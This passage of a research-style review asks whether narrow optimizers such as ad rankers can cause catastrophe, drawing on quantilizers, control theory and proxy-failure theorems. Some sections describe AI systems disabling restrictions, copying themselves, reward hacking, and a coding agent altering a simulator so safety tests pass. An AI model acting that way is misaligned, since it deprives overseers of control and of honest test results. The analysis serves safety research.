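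In Christiano's story, the loss of control is permanent because the AI systems have become more powerful than people. Pricing programs and ad rankers would not have that power, so someone would have to explain why people who can still switch them off never do. Dependence and lobbying explain this only in part. Even a complete explanation would weaken but not refute the claim that catastrophe requires a broad action space, because the story needs a great many different optimizers.

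### Kovarik and colleagues: restrictions fail against a powerful agent

Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson address limits on actions directly in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They lay out a typical argument for the hypothesis to find out what sort of model could test that argument, but they don't take a position on whether the hypothesis is true.

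The argument has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define formally.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Taken far enough, the disruption kills everyone, because people depend on the environment to survive.
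4. Restricting the agent's actions will, by default, fail to prevent this if the agent is powerful enough.

The paper gives several reasons for the last step. The world contains people, companies and governments that the agent can act through, and economic and cultural pressures it can exploit. The agent might also build tools or copies of itself, disable whatever enforces the restriction, or take a permitted action that has effects nobody foresaw. The paper's example is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot can obey and still influence what happens outside the circle, for example by giving advice that makes it indispensable.

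Some of these possibilities don't apply to narrow optimizers, because an ad ranker that copies itself to another computer or disables its own controls is no longer narrow. But a ranker can act through people, and have effects that nobody foresaw, just by choosing ads. If it keeps favoring one industry's ads, that industry will grow, hire more people and gain political influence. Designers can also be wrong about which actions a system can take. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests whose instructions told the AI company's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet.

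The argument depends heavily on the words "powerful enough". The hypothesis is about arbitrarily powerful optimization, and the paper distinguishes it from predictions about real systems and from estimates of how much optimization it would take to cause extinction. More power also doesn't help an optimizer whose actions can't affect the wider world, such as a chess engine connected only to a board.

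Step 4 therefore assumes that almost any set of options connected to the real world includes some sequence of actions that ends in extinction. This is plausible for an AI that can write anything to people. It's much less clear for one that picks from 1,000 finished ads, and the paper doesn't argue for that case specifically.

#### What a model must contain

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has aimed it at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon moves. We can't test Bob's claim with a model in which the Moon stands still, however accurate the model is otherwise. Likewise, we can't test the argument for extinction with a model unless it contains what the argument is about. The table applies the paper's conditions to chess and to simple simulations of an ad market and a stock market.

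| Condition | Chess | Simulated ad market | Simulated stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its makers were trying to represent the thing under study reasonably accurately | Holds for studying chess, fails for studying AI risk | Holds for studying clicks, fails for studying AI risk | Holds for studying prices, fails for studying AI risk |
| It represents what people care about, but not as ready-made labels such as "harm" | Fails: nothing on the board represents it | Fails: a user is just a set of click rates | Fails: a trader is just an account balance |
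| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | Fails: the board and rules are fixed | Fails: only ads and clicks change | Fails: the factories behind the shares aren't in the model |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | Fails: the worst outcome is a lost game | Fails: the worst outcome is that nobody clicks | Fails: the worst outcome is that all prices fall to zero |
| It allows at least one of the ways around restrictions, such as other agents who react | Holds: the opponent reacts | Holds if advertisers or users adapt | Holds if other traders adapt |

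In the video game Coast Runners, a player can crash a racing boat, which one could interpret as the captain's death, but the paper says this isn't enough to meet the extinction condition. Even a perfect simulation of the world with people in it would not meet the condition if nobody had tied its results to human well-being.

No optimizer, narrow or broad, can cause extinction in any of the three models in the table, so safe behavior in such a model is no evidence that narrowness keeps people safe. The real ad and stock markets meet all the conditions because they are part of the real world, but a real chess engine meets them for the same reason. The conditions identify models in which a catastrophe could show up, but they don't identify which action spaces are dangerous.

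A rigorous proof would also require a model in which a team of outstanding experts could find strategies and prove them near-optimal. Toy problems meet this requirement, but the real world does not. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets all their other conditions will be too complex to meet this one. If so, the danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods", and for now neither side could prove whether an optimizer could cause a catastrophe by acting through people and institutions.

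### The one-bit lever

Some decisions have only two options but enormous consequences. A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons makes a yes-or-no choice, which is one bit, compared with ten for the ad ranker. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) discusses the risks of bringing AI into decisions about using nuclear weapons, which it counts among the high-stakes decisions that could end in catastrophe. An AI that made only the launch decision would have two possible actions, the fewest that still allow a choice.

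Suppose a military trains a system that can only launch nuclear weapons or hold fire, and scores it in exercises on how often it launches when an enemy has attacked. Few of the exercises contain false alarms, so a system that launches at every alarm scores very well. Once in service, it launches at the first false alarm and starts a nuclear war. The score was a proxy for keeping the country safe, but the behavior that earned a high score destroyed the country. If civilization never recovers, a system with two options has caused a world-scale catastrophe. Anyone who measures breadth by the number of options would then have to give up the claim that catastrophe requires a broad action space.

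An AI with this choice might well say yes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. The article argues, however, that AI is unlikely to start a real nuclear war. Those language models are also very different from a system trained only to say yes or no. But people would have to rely on simulated crises to train that system too, since they couldn't use real launches.

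The usual reply is that the broad range of actions is still there, but people built it into the machinery behind the button. Saying "launch" works only because thousands of people have built warheads, chosen targets and trained crews to obey the order. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* describes some of this machinery, including redundant command systems and deep bunkers. Some countries have also authorized retaliation in advance or partly automated it, as with the UK's "letter of last resort" and the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system. These arrangements make it hard for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing a country's leaders.

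This reply is right about where the breadth comes from. But if the machinery counts as part of the system's action space, then so does everything else the system can set in motion. Breadth would then be the same thing as reach, and the claim would be trivially true.

Narrowness is better measured by the size of a single act than by the number of options. The launch system has only two options, but it isn't a narrow optimizer, because launching an arsenal has an enormous effect. The claim is then about systems like the ad ranker, which does very little each time it shows one person an ad. Such a system could cause a catastrophe only if its small effects added up or if one of them set off something much larger.

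Nuclear weapons are still relevant to the ad ranker and the feed because people have built other systems, such as elections, that turn small changes into large ones. An election decides who controls a government, and sometimes a nuclear arsenal. If the winning margin is less than one percentage point, half a percent of voters changing sides is enough to reverse the result. A feed can't launch weapons, but it has billions of chances to influence voters. Refuting the claim this way would require showing that maximizing clicks systematically favors leaders who are more likely to start a nuclear war. If Russell is right that it favors extreme voters, that would be partial support, but those voters might not elect reckless leaders, and even a reckless leader might not start a war.

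## How the number of options, repetition and damping limit harm

Simple mathematics limits the harm that an ad ranker with a short list of options can do. The limit is firm for a single choice, but it holds for repeated choices only if their harms don't combine.

### One choice from an ordinary supply

Suppose a website has n ads and shows one at random, and let h be the average harm that an ad does. The site then replaces the random choice with a ranker. Whichever ad the ranker picks, that ad can't do more harm than all n ads put together, which is n × h. So

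expected harm of the chosen ad ≤ n × h.

If the average ad costs its viewer a hundredth of a cent and there are 1,000 ads, the ranker's choice costs the viewer at most ten cents. The limit also holds on average if the site draws a fresh set of n ads for each visitor at random from a larger supply, where h is the average over that supply.

This limit favors the skeptics because it doesn't depend on how the ranker chooses. Even a superintelligent ranker optimizing for harm couldn't exceed it. Each extra bit of choice doubles the number of options, so it at most doubles the limit. The ranker may also do much less harm than the limit allows. If the most-clicked ads are the least harmful, it does less harm than choosing at random would.

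The harm comes close to the limit when nearly all of it comes from rare ads that also get the most clicks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares safe choice to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. If the heap holds a million apples, someone who takes 1,000 at random and prefers rotten ones will find the rotten one about once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 times as often as someone who takes a single apple. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about language models that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. How often they find a rare exploit depends on n and on how common the exploit was to begin with.

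The AI researcher Jessica Taylor used this kind of limit to design a safer AI in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, described her main result in its announcement *New paper* (2015). Picking from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the whole set, and picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

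Carey (2019) states the reason formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If action a has probability D(a) in the ordinary supply, a quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. A ranker that takes the best of n random ads picks ad a with probability at most n × D(a), because a has to be among the n draws. This is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A commenter on *Explained simply*, a forum post about quantilizers, recommends taking the best of n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

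Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the system's score differed from what its designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a system that fully optimized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the full optimizers on all three tasks, but the hopping task was the only one where a quantilizer clearly beat a system that imitated all the demonstrations.

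*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify how much they weaken an agent's planning in general. This objection applies to making a capable agent less effective on purpose, whereas an ad ranker with 1,000 options is subject to the limit on harm even if nobody planned it.

#### When the limit fails

The limit assumes that harm is never negative. Suppose one ad does $1,000 of harm, another does $1,000 of good and the rest do nothing. The average net harm is zero, but the ranker may choose the harmful ad every time. To apply the limit, we have to average the harms without subtracting the benefits, and that average may be large. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Political ads before a close election might fit this description, since any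 of them could help a very good or a very bad candidate win.

We also have to count every ad the system chose from. If the first stage of Meta's ad system also selects for clicks, n is tens of millions, even though the final stage receives only a few thousand.

The assumption that ads come from an ordinary supply fails when a system generates its own ads. The system can show an ad that nobody would otherwise have made, so D(a) is zero and we can't infer the ad's harm from the average harm of ordinary ads. Carey proves that there is then no guaranteed minimum for how well the system performs.

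The limit also weakens quickly if the supply changes step by step. Suppose a generator writes ordinary ads at first, and every month its owner retrains it to write ads like the winners, each the best of 1,000. If a harmful type of ad was rare enough at the start, it could become 1,000 times as common after one month, a million times after two and a billion times after three. Human advertisers who copy whatever gets clicks change the supply in the same way, though more slowly.

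### When the choices repeat

Now suppose the ranker makes T choices from the same supply, and each choice does its own separate harm. Random ads then do T × h of harm in total, and the ranker does at most T × n × h, which is still n times as much. If a random ad costs its viewer a hundredth of a cent on average, then at 3.6 billion views a day, random choice does $360,000 of harm a day. A ranker choosing from 1,000 ads could do at most $360 million a day, or over $130 billion a year, so the limit allows large-scale harm.

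This limit is more reassuring about catastrophe. If showing random ads for a century has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilization through the effects of a single ad, the ranker's chance of doing so is at most about one in a million.

But the harm may depend on the whole sequence. Suppose it occurs only if a person sees ten particular ads in a particular order. A site that picks at random from 1,000 ads produces that sequence once in 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ tries, while a ranker can produce it every time. With n options and T choices, the factor is nᵀ, which here is 10³⁰ instead of 1,000, so the limit is useless. Even if the sequence would kill all 8 billion people, showing ten random ads would cause only 8 × 10⁻²¹ expected deaths. A perfect safety record for random ads would therefore be no evidence that the ranker is safe.

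The sequence doesn't have to be so exact. Suppose one ad in 100 spreads fear about a bank, and customers withdraw their savings only after seeing ten such ads in a row. The chance that ten random ads are all frightening is 1 in 10²⁰. But a ranker with 1,000 random ads to choose from will almost always find a frightening one. If frightening ads get clicks, the ranker could show ten in a row to nearly everyone. The withdrawals also interact, because a bank that can easily repay a few customers may fail if all its customers withdraw at once.

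Many harms probably lie between these extremes. For example, an ad for a quick loan followed by an ad for a casino might do harm that neither would do alone. If each harm depends on at most k of the choices, the factor is at most n to the power k. With 1,000 options, the factor is at most a million for harms that depend on two ads and a billion for harms that depend on three.

A loose limit on harm isn't evidence of danger. If no sequence of ten ads does terrible harm, the ranker can't cause it, however many sequences it could produce. Interaction between ads only means that skeptics can't use the limit as proof of safety and have to argue from facts about people and institutions.

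Quantilizers have the same problem with repetition. A comment on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* notes that chaining together 100 actions from the 99th percentile is different from picking a plan from the 99th percentile. If a quantilizer picks a whole plan from the top 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If it picks 100 actions separately from the top 1%, the factor can be as large as 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden harm is a penalty at each step, so the total is again a sum.

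Choices can also do harm together when each one looks normal. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy that gives insulin to patients with diabetes is scored partly on the insulin's cost. The policy learned to choose slightly smaller doses a little more often. Each choice stayed close to the base policy's, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on the probabilities of individual actions can't, in general, guarantee a good result, but that strict enough limits on how often the system reaches each *state*, such as a given blood sugar level, can. In the insulin experiment, the best limit on states and actions together cut the true loss by about a third compared with the base policy, while no limit on action probabilities alone did better than the base policy.

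### How one input can steer several things

Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how inputs change a system over time, explains how a narrow action can have varied effects. Suppose a feed can influence only the rate at which people join a political movement. Let x be the number of members, v the number who join each day, and u the feed's effect on that rate. From one day to the next,

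x' = x + v and v' = v + u.

If the movement starts with x₀ members and v₀ people joining a day, then after two days

x = x₀ + 2v₀ + u₁ and v = v₀ + u₁ + u₂.

The feed can control both the number of members and the rate at which people join by using one kind of input twice. The first input, u₁, can set the number of members to anything, and the second, u₂, can then set the rate. For example, to go from an empty movement to one with 100 members and nobody joining, the feed needs u₁ = 100 and u₂ = −100.

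The mathematician Rudolf Kalman found a general condition for when this works. Let **x** be a list of N variables. The matrix A describes how they affect one another from one step to the next, and B describes how the input enters, so that **x**' = A**x** + Bu. The input can steer all N variables to any values if and only if none of

B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B

is a combination of the others. B is the immediate effect of a push, and AB is its effect one step later. In the example of the political movement, writing the number of members first, B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). A push changes only the rate at first, but after another day it has changed the membership too. Because the early and late effects differ, the feed can mix them to produce any change. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, give the everyday example of balancing a stick on one's palm, where moving the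 hand controls both the stick's position and its speed.

Kalman's condition fails for a simple network in which one person influences two followers who have no other influences and no memory of their own. Liu and Barabási show that the followers then always move in a fixed proportion, so influencing the central person can't move one follower without the other.

*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarizes a 2011 study by Liu, Slotine and Barabási of how many members of a network someone has to influence directly to control all of it. The number of these "driver nodes" depends mainly on how links are distributed among the members. Dense networks with evenly spread links need only a few, and driver nodes tend not to be the members with the most links. This suggests that someone could control a large network through a few unremarkable members.

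*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) disputes this explanation and argues that controllability depends instead on how each member changes by itself. Suppose the first follower keeps 90% of their current opinion from one day to the next and the second keeps 50%. An early push will have faded more in the second follower than in the first by the time a later push arrives. Kalman's condition therefore holds, and a single input at the center can move the two followers independently.

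However, such control can require very large pushes. To move the first follower by 1 and leave the second where they were, the person at the center has to push by 2.5 one day and by −1.25 the next. If the second follower keeps 89% instead of 50%, the pushes have to be 100 and −89. Both cases satisfy Kalman's condition, because it allows pushes of any size.

An ad ranker chooses separately for each of its billions of users, so it doesn't need to find a few driver nodes. It is limited instead by how little each choice affects a user.

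### Damping

Small pushes can add up to a large change if nothing undoes them. Suppose that u in the example of the political movement can't exceed 0.01, in whatever units we use to measure the movement. If the feed pushes as hard as it can in the same direction for 100 steps, starting from rest, then v rises to 1 and x reaches

0.01 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 49.5.

That is nearly 5,000 times the size of one push. This can happen without planning, as long as the feed's pushes keep going in the same direction.

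*Damping* is the tendency of a system to return toward its earlier state after a push. In the damped system

x' = 0.9x + u,

x loses a tenth of its value at each step. When x is 0.1, it loses 0.01, which is as much as the largest push can add. Starting from zero, x can therefore never go beyond 0.1, however long the pushing continues. This system meets Kalman's condition too, so meeting the condition doesn't mean that small inputs can take a system far.

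More generally, if a fraction a of x remains after each step, and a is less than 1, x can't go beyond 0.01/(1 − a). The table shows the effect of pushing by 0.01 at every step.

| Share of x that remains after each step | x after 100 steps | x after 1,000 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 10 | None |
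| 101% | 1.7 | 21,000 | None |

In the last row, each change makes the next one larger, which is the opposite of damping. This happens in a bank run, when customers withdraw their money because others are doing so. After 100 steps, x is less than twice as large as in the row above, but after 1,000 it is about 2,000 times as large. People who watched only the early steps might not realize how different the two systems are.

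To cap the harm, damping also has to act on the variable that measures it. If v in the example of the political movement loses a tenth of its value at each step but x doesn't, x still reaches 9 after 100 steps and has no ceiling. Public fear of nuclear power may fade in a few years, but the plants that closed in the meantime don't reopen by themselves. A world-scale catastrophe is permanent by definition, so it has to involve some change that damping doesn't undo.

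Some damping happens because people get bored with a message or start to distrust it. Institutions also add damping on purpose. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading after a sudden fall in prices.

### Ashby's law: precise control and crude disturbance

Skeptics can also draw on the law of *requisite variety*, which W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, proposed in the 1950s. Under this law, a system needs many different responses to keep things steady against many different disturbances. Suppose there are a million possible disturbances, and each would lead to a different outcome if the system always responded in the same way. A system with 1,000 responses can reduce the million outcomes to 1,000 at best. In bits, that is roughly 20 (disturbances) − 10 (responses) = 10 (outcomes).

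Having few options limits precise control. To hide a crime wave for years, as in the scenario that Ngo criticized, a system would need a suitable response to every new survey and every curious journalist. A system that can only choose among 1,000 ads probably doesn't have one. Repetition loosens this limit, since choosing an ad on each of 100 page views gives the system about 1,000 bits of choice, but many disturbances need a response before that many page views have occurred.

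Ashby's law doesn't limit how large a disturbance a system can cause. Someone who can only hold a ship's rudder straight or turn it hard to the left can't dock the ship, but they can run it aground. The law therefore limits the harm from a narrow optimizer only if that harm requires precision. Starting a bank run may require very little. Keeping a harm going for years while people try to stop it would usually require more, because the system would have to counter their attempts, including attempts to switch it off.

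### What to measure in a real case

To find out whether the n-times limit protects people from a real ad ranker, researchers would have to test whether its harms interact. They could show loan ads to one group, casino ads to another, both to a third and neither to a fourth. If the loan ads cost the average person $1, the casino ads $2 and both $10, the harms interact. For harms that spread from person to person, such as a bank run, they would have to compare whole towns.

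A company couldn't test every combination of 1,000 ads, since they form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Records of past choices don't solve this. Statisticians can use old data to estimate how a new policy would perform by weighting each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that these weights multiply from step to step, so their variance may grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the records came from random choices among 1,000 ads, the company would need about 10³⁰ recorded sequences of ten ads to expect to see a particular one.

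Researchers would also have to measure damping, for example by changing what some users see for a week, then stopping and checking how much of the effect remains. If 90% remains a week later, the effect of constant pushing can grow to at most ten times that of one week's push. If 99.9% remains, the limit is 1,000 times. Approaching that limit would take many years, but researchers could hardly distinguish such weak damping from none in a month-long study.

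A system that recovers from a small push may not recover from a large one. A bank can recover from a few withdrawals, but not if customers ask for more money than it can raise. Researchers therefore have to compare the ceiling with the point at which the system stops recovering. If the ceiling is well below that point, the ranker can't push the system that far, however long the ranker runs. But ten rankers pushing in the same direction would raise the ceiling tenfold.

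## What theorems and experiments on proxy failure assume about actions

Several theorems show that a system with an incomplete or slightly wrong goal eventually makes things much worse. Most of them don't list the system's possible actions and instead assume it can move the world to any state that resources allow, which is far more than an ad ranker can do. Whether a theorem applies to narrow optimizers therefore depends on how it represents what the system can do.

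### Leaving something out of the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people want more of, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes, though all of them affect true utility.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If each attribute starts at 5 and can't go below zero, a system that maximizes only revenue plus quality will raise both to about 7.1 and cut the other two to zero. This proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

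Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the proxy includes revenue but not diversity. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could cut it a little more and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

Their main theorem concerns how bad this gets. It assumes that for every utility level u, the set of states with

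C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, where C is the resource constraint and U is true utility. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, whatever level of utility we name, true utility eventually falls to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out.

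Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research, gives a simpler example that shows why the last condition matters. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximizes only happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0 if beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would end with a true utility of about −96. Lowering beauty from −10 to −100 would gain it less than 0.0001 units of happiness. The theorem is therefore about a system that takes every available gain, however tiny.

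The theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) relies on an assumption they call complete optimization. The system must be able to bring the proxy arbitrarily close to the highest value that *any* possible state allows, so its actions must give it some way to trade away everything the proxy omits. A NeurIPS peer reviewer's rough summary of the theorem was that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if part of the space is arbitrarily bad. To apply this to an ad ranker, we would also have to know whether ads can bring the world to that part of the space.

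This doesn't require many kinds of action. In Neth's example, one dial that moves resources from beauty to happiness is enough to bring utility to −96. But if the dial can't push beauty below 1, turning it all the way leaves utility at 5.2 at worst. The loss depends on how much the dial can change the world, so the theorem gives no reason to think that having few options is safe if each can be used without limit.

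A real ranker's actions also tend to change several attributes together. An ad for a useful product may raise both revenue and the buyer's well-being, and the ranker can't use that ad to raise revenue alone. This protects people as long as useful ads get the most clicks. If scam ads get more, the ranker raises revenue by showing ads that harm buyers.

#### When the system can't touch what the proxy omits

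Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy weighs the remaining attributes as people would, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so the loss disappears.

An ordinary chess engine meets the first condition because nothing away from the board depends on its moves. The ads that an ad company's ranker selects affect people's savings, diets and votes, though the company might believe the ranker affects only revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A narrow action space helps with this only if it prevents the system from affecting what the proxy leaves out.

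Their other remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy. They prove that this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources, the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the time, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Each choice by an ad ranker is small, but billions of them a day can change things faster than a company revises its metrics.

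#### Neth's critique

Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any loss. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximizing happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because beauty reaches its lower limit before the system can do net harm.

The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest value. Someone who believes that nothing could be worse than human extinction has such a utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply to their values, even though optimizing a proxy could still do terrible damage by their standards.

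Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. In his example, people start with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

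Actual Balance is easy to satisfy for the attributes that matter most here. The number of people alive is well above zero, and almost everyone would agree that a world with nobody in it would be worse. So whether proxy failure causes extinction depends mostly on whether the system can push that attribute to its minimum. Neth's model assumes that it can, but he notes that if other things also change the world, "lack of control might prevent proxy failure". Damping, for example, can undo a system's small pushes before they add up. Neth warns against relying on this, because outside changes won't always work in our favor. His results also concern the long run and don't establish how quickly a proxy fails.

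A system that controls very little can still fail its designers. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a stepping stone on the way to a goal worth a large reward M. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the stepping stone. Going on to the goal commits the agent to a long wait before it can earn more. If the wait is 100 steps, going on earns about M/100 per step, while staying earns M/20, so the agent stays at the stepping stone forever. For an ad ranker, a click is a stepping stone to a sale, and a small reward for clicks could likewise lead it to show ads that people click on but never buy from. Both failures deprive people of something they could have had without destroying anything they already have.

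### How much a safe proxy has to specify

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues explicitly includes the system's options. Their model has a set of policies, a set of outcomes, and a true reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome. They compare two ways the system could act when it knows nothing about what people want.

The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was.

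The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward when an agent knows the world perfectly but maximizes a goal that contains no information about people's preferences. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it, so Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. They call any expected reward below a safety threshold V† catastrophic. This threshold lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the random-goal case. Such an outcome need not be permanent, so their definition is looser than the one for a world-scale catastrophe.

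An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which any available policy can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that a proxy r̂ can keep a fully capable agent at or above the safety threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward r*. On the right, d measures how different two probabilities are:

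d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and p is one in a million. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, then d is about 2.33, and a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.45, then d is about 0.00725, and the minimum is about 7,000 bits. A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least as many such choices as bits.

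A large company could collect either number, but Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is much larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes for an AI that maintains a company's software. The designers also don't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach, so their proxy has to rank perhaps millions or billions of alternatives, which is why the formula divides by attainability.

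The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since a world in which one more person sees a shoe ad is almost exactly as good as one in which they don't. A second theorem groups outcomes so that all those in a group have the same value. Its bound has the same form but tends to be lower, because reaching a group is easier than reaching one particular outcome. Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable doesn't help predict which are good.

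#### What this implies for narrow systems

The implications for narrow systems are this report's interpretation, not a result in the paper. Taking policies away from a system can lower an outcome's attainability but never raise it. Lower attainability, by itself, increases the number of bits that the theorem requires, so narrowness doesn't help through its effect on attainability.

Narrowing the range of actions can help by closing the gap between V̄ and V₀. If no available policy can take the world far from normal, then even a perfectly informed agent with a random goal will leave the world nearly normal, so V̄ rises toward V₀. Once V̄ + σ̄/2 reaches V₀, no safety threshold fits between them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

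This is the case for a chess engine, whatever its goal, because it can only move pieces. It is less clear for an ad ranker. The world would survive if the ranker's random goal were to sell as much fishing tackle as possible, but we would have to know what the best possible sequences of ads could do for *every* such goal, including some that nobody would think of. The theorem takes the effects of the available policies as given, so it can't settle the question for an ad ranker.

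Marklund and colleagues' example of a power grid shows how one catastrophe can combine narrow and broad actions. A coding agent gets a reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to prevent damage when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A narrow system that could only set the limits could still loosen them, but it couldn't change the simulator. The tests might then reveal the danger in time, but only if they were good enough and somebody acted on the results.

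*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that too much optimization leads to an irreversible loss of control. The early steps of the argument could apply to an ad ranker. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, the objective never captures exactly what the developers want, and nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. But the last step is about general-purpose AI agents, which have reasons to keep themselves running, become more capable and resist correction. An ad ranker may also score better if nobody switches it off, but none of the actions available to it would stop an engineer from doing so.

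### Simulations with few actions

A proxy can diverge from its target even when a system has very few options. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training AI policies in four simulated environments with nine flawed proxies. They varied the size of the neural networks to test whether larger ones earned less true reward.

| Environment | What the policy chooses | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
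|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of a few cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | One of 3 changes to restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | One of 18 moves | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | Dose of insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the policy's behavior changed suddenly once the network reached a certain size. For example, one traffic policy had to help cars merge onto a highway. The goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged their car and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept moving fast while those on the ramp were stuck.

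The epidemic policy, with three actions, did worse by this test than the Atari player, with eighteen. The environments also differ in their proxies, dynamics and training methods, so this doesn't mean that having fewer actions is more dangerous. In one Atari task, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks that survived longer also scored more points, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. The Atari results also depend on whether the experiment varies network size or training time. Under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward eventually fell when the player was trained for longer.

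Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, which rounded the cars' accelerations, is a better test because it kept the task and the network's size the same. Finer control lowered the true reward, but the experiment doesn't show whether coarser control would have prevented the failure in other tasks, or whether adding new *kinds* of action has the same effect.

Some of the failures are also much milder than the word "misaligned" suggests. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But restrictions imposed when few people were visibly ill might have caused public unrest. In the diabetes task, the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar,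 but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

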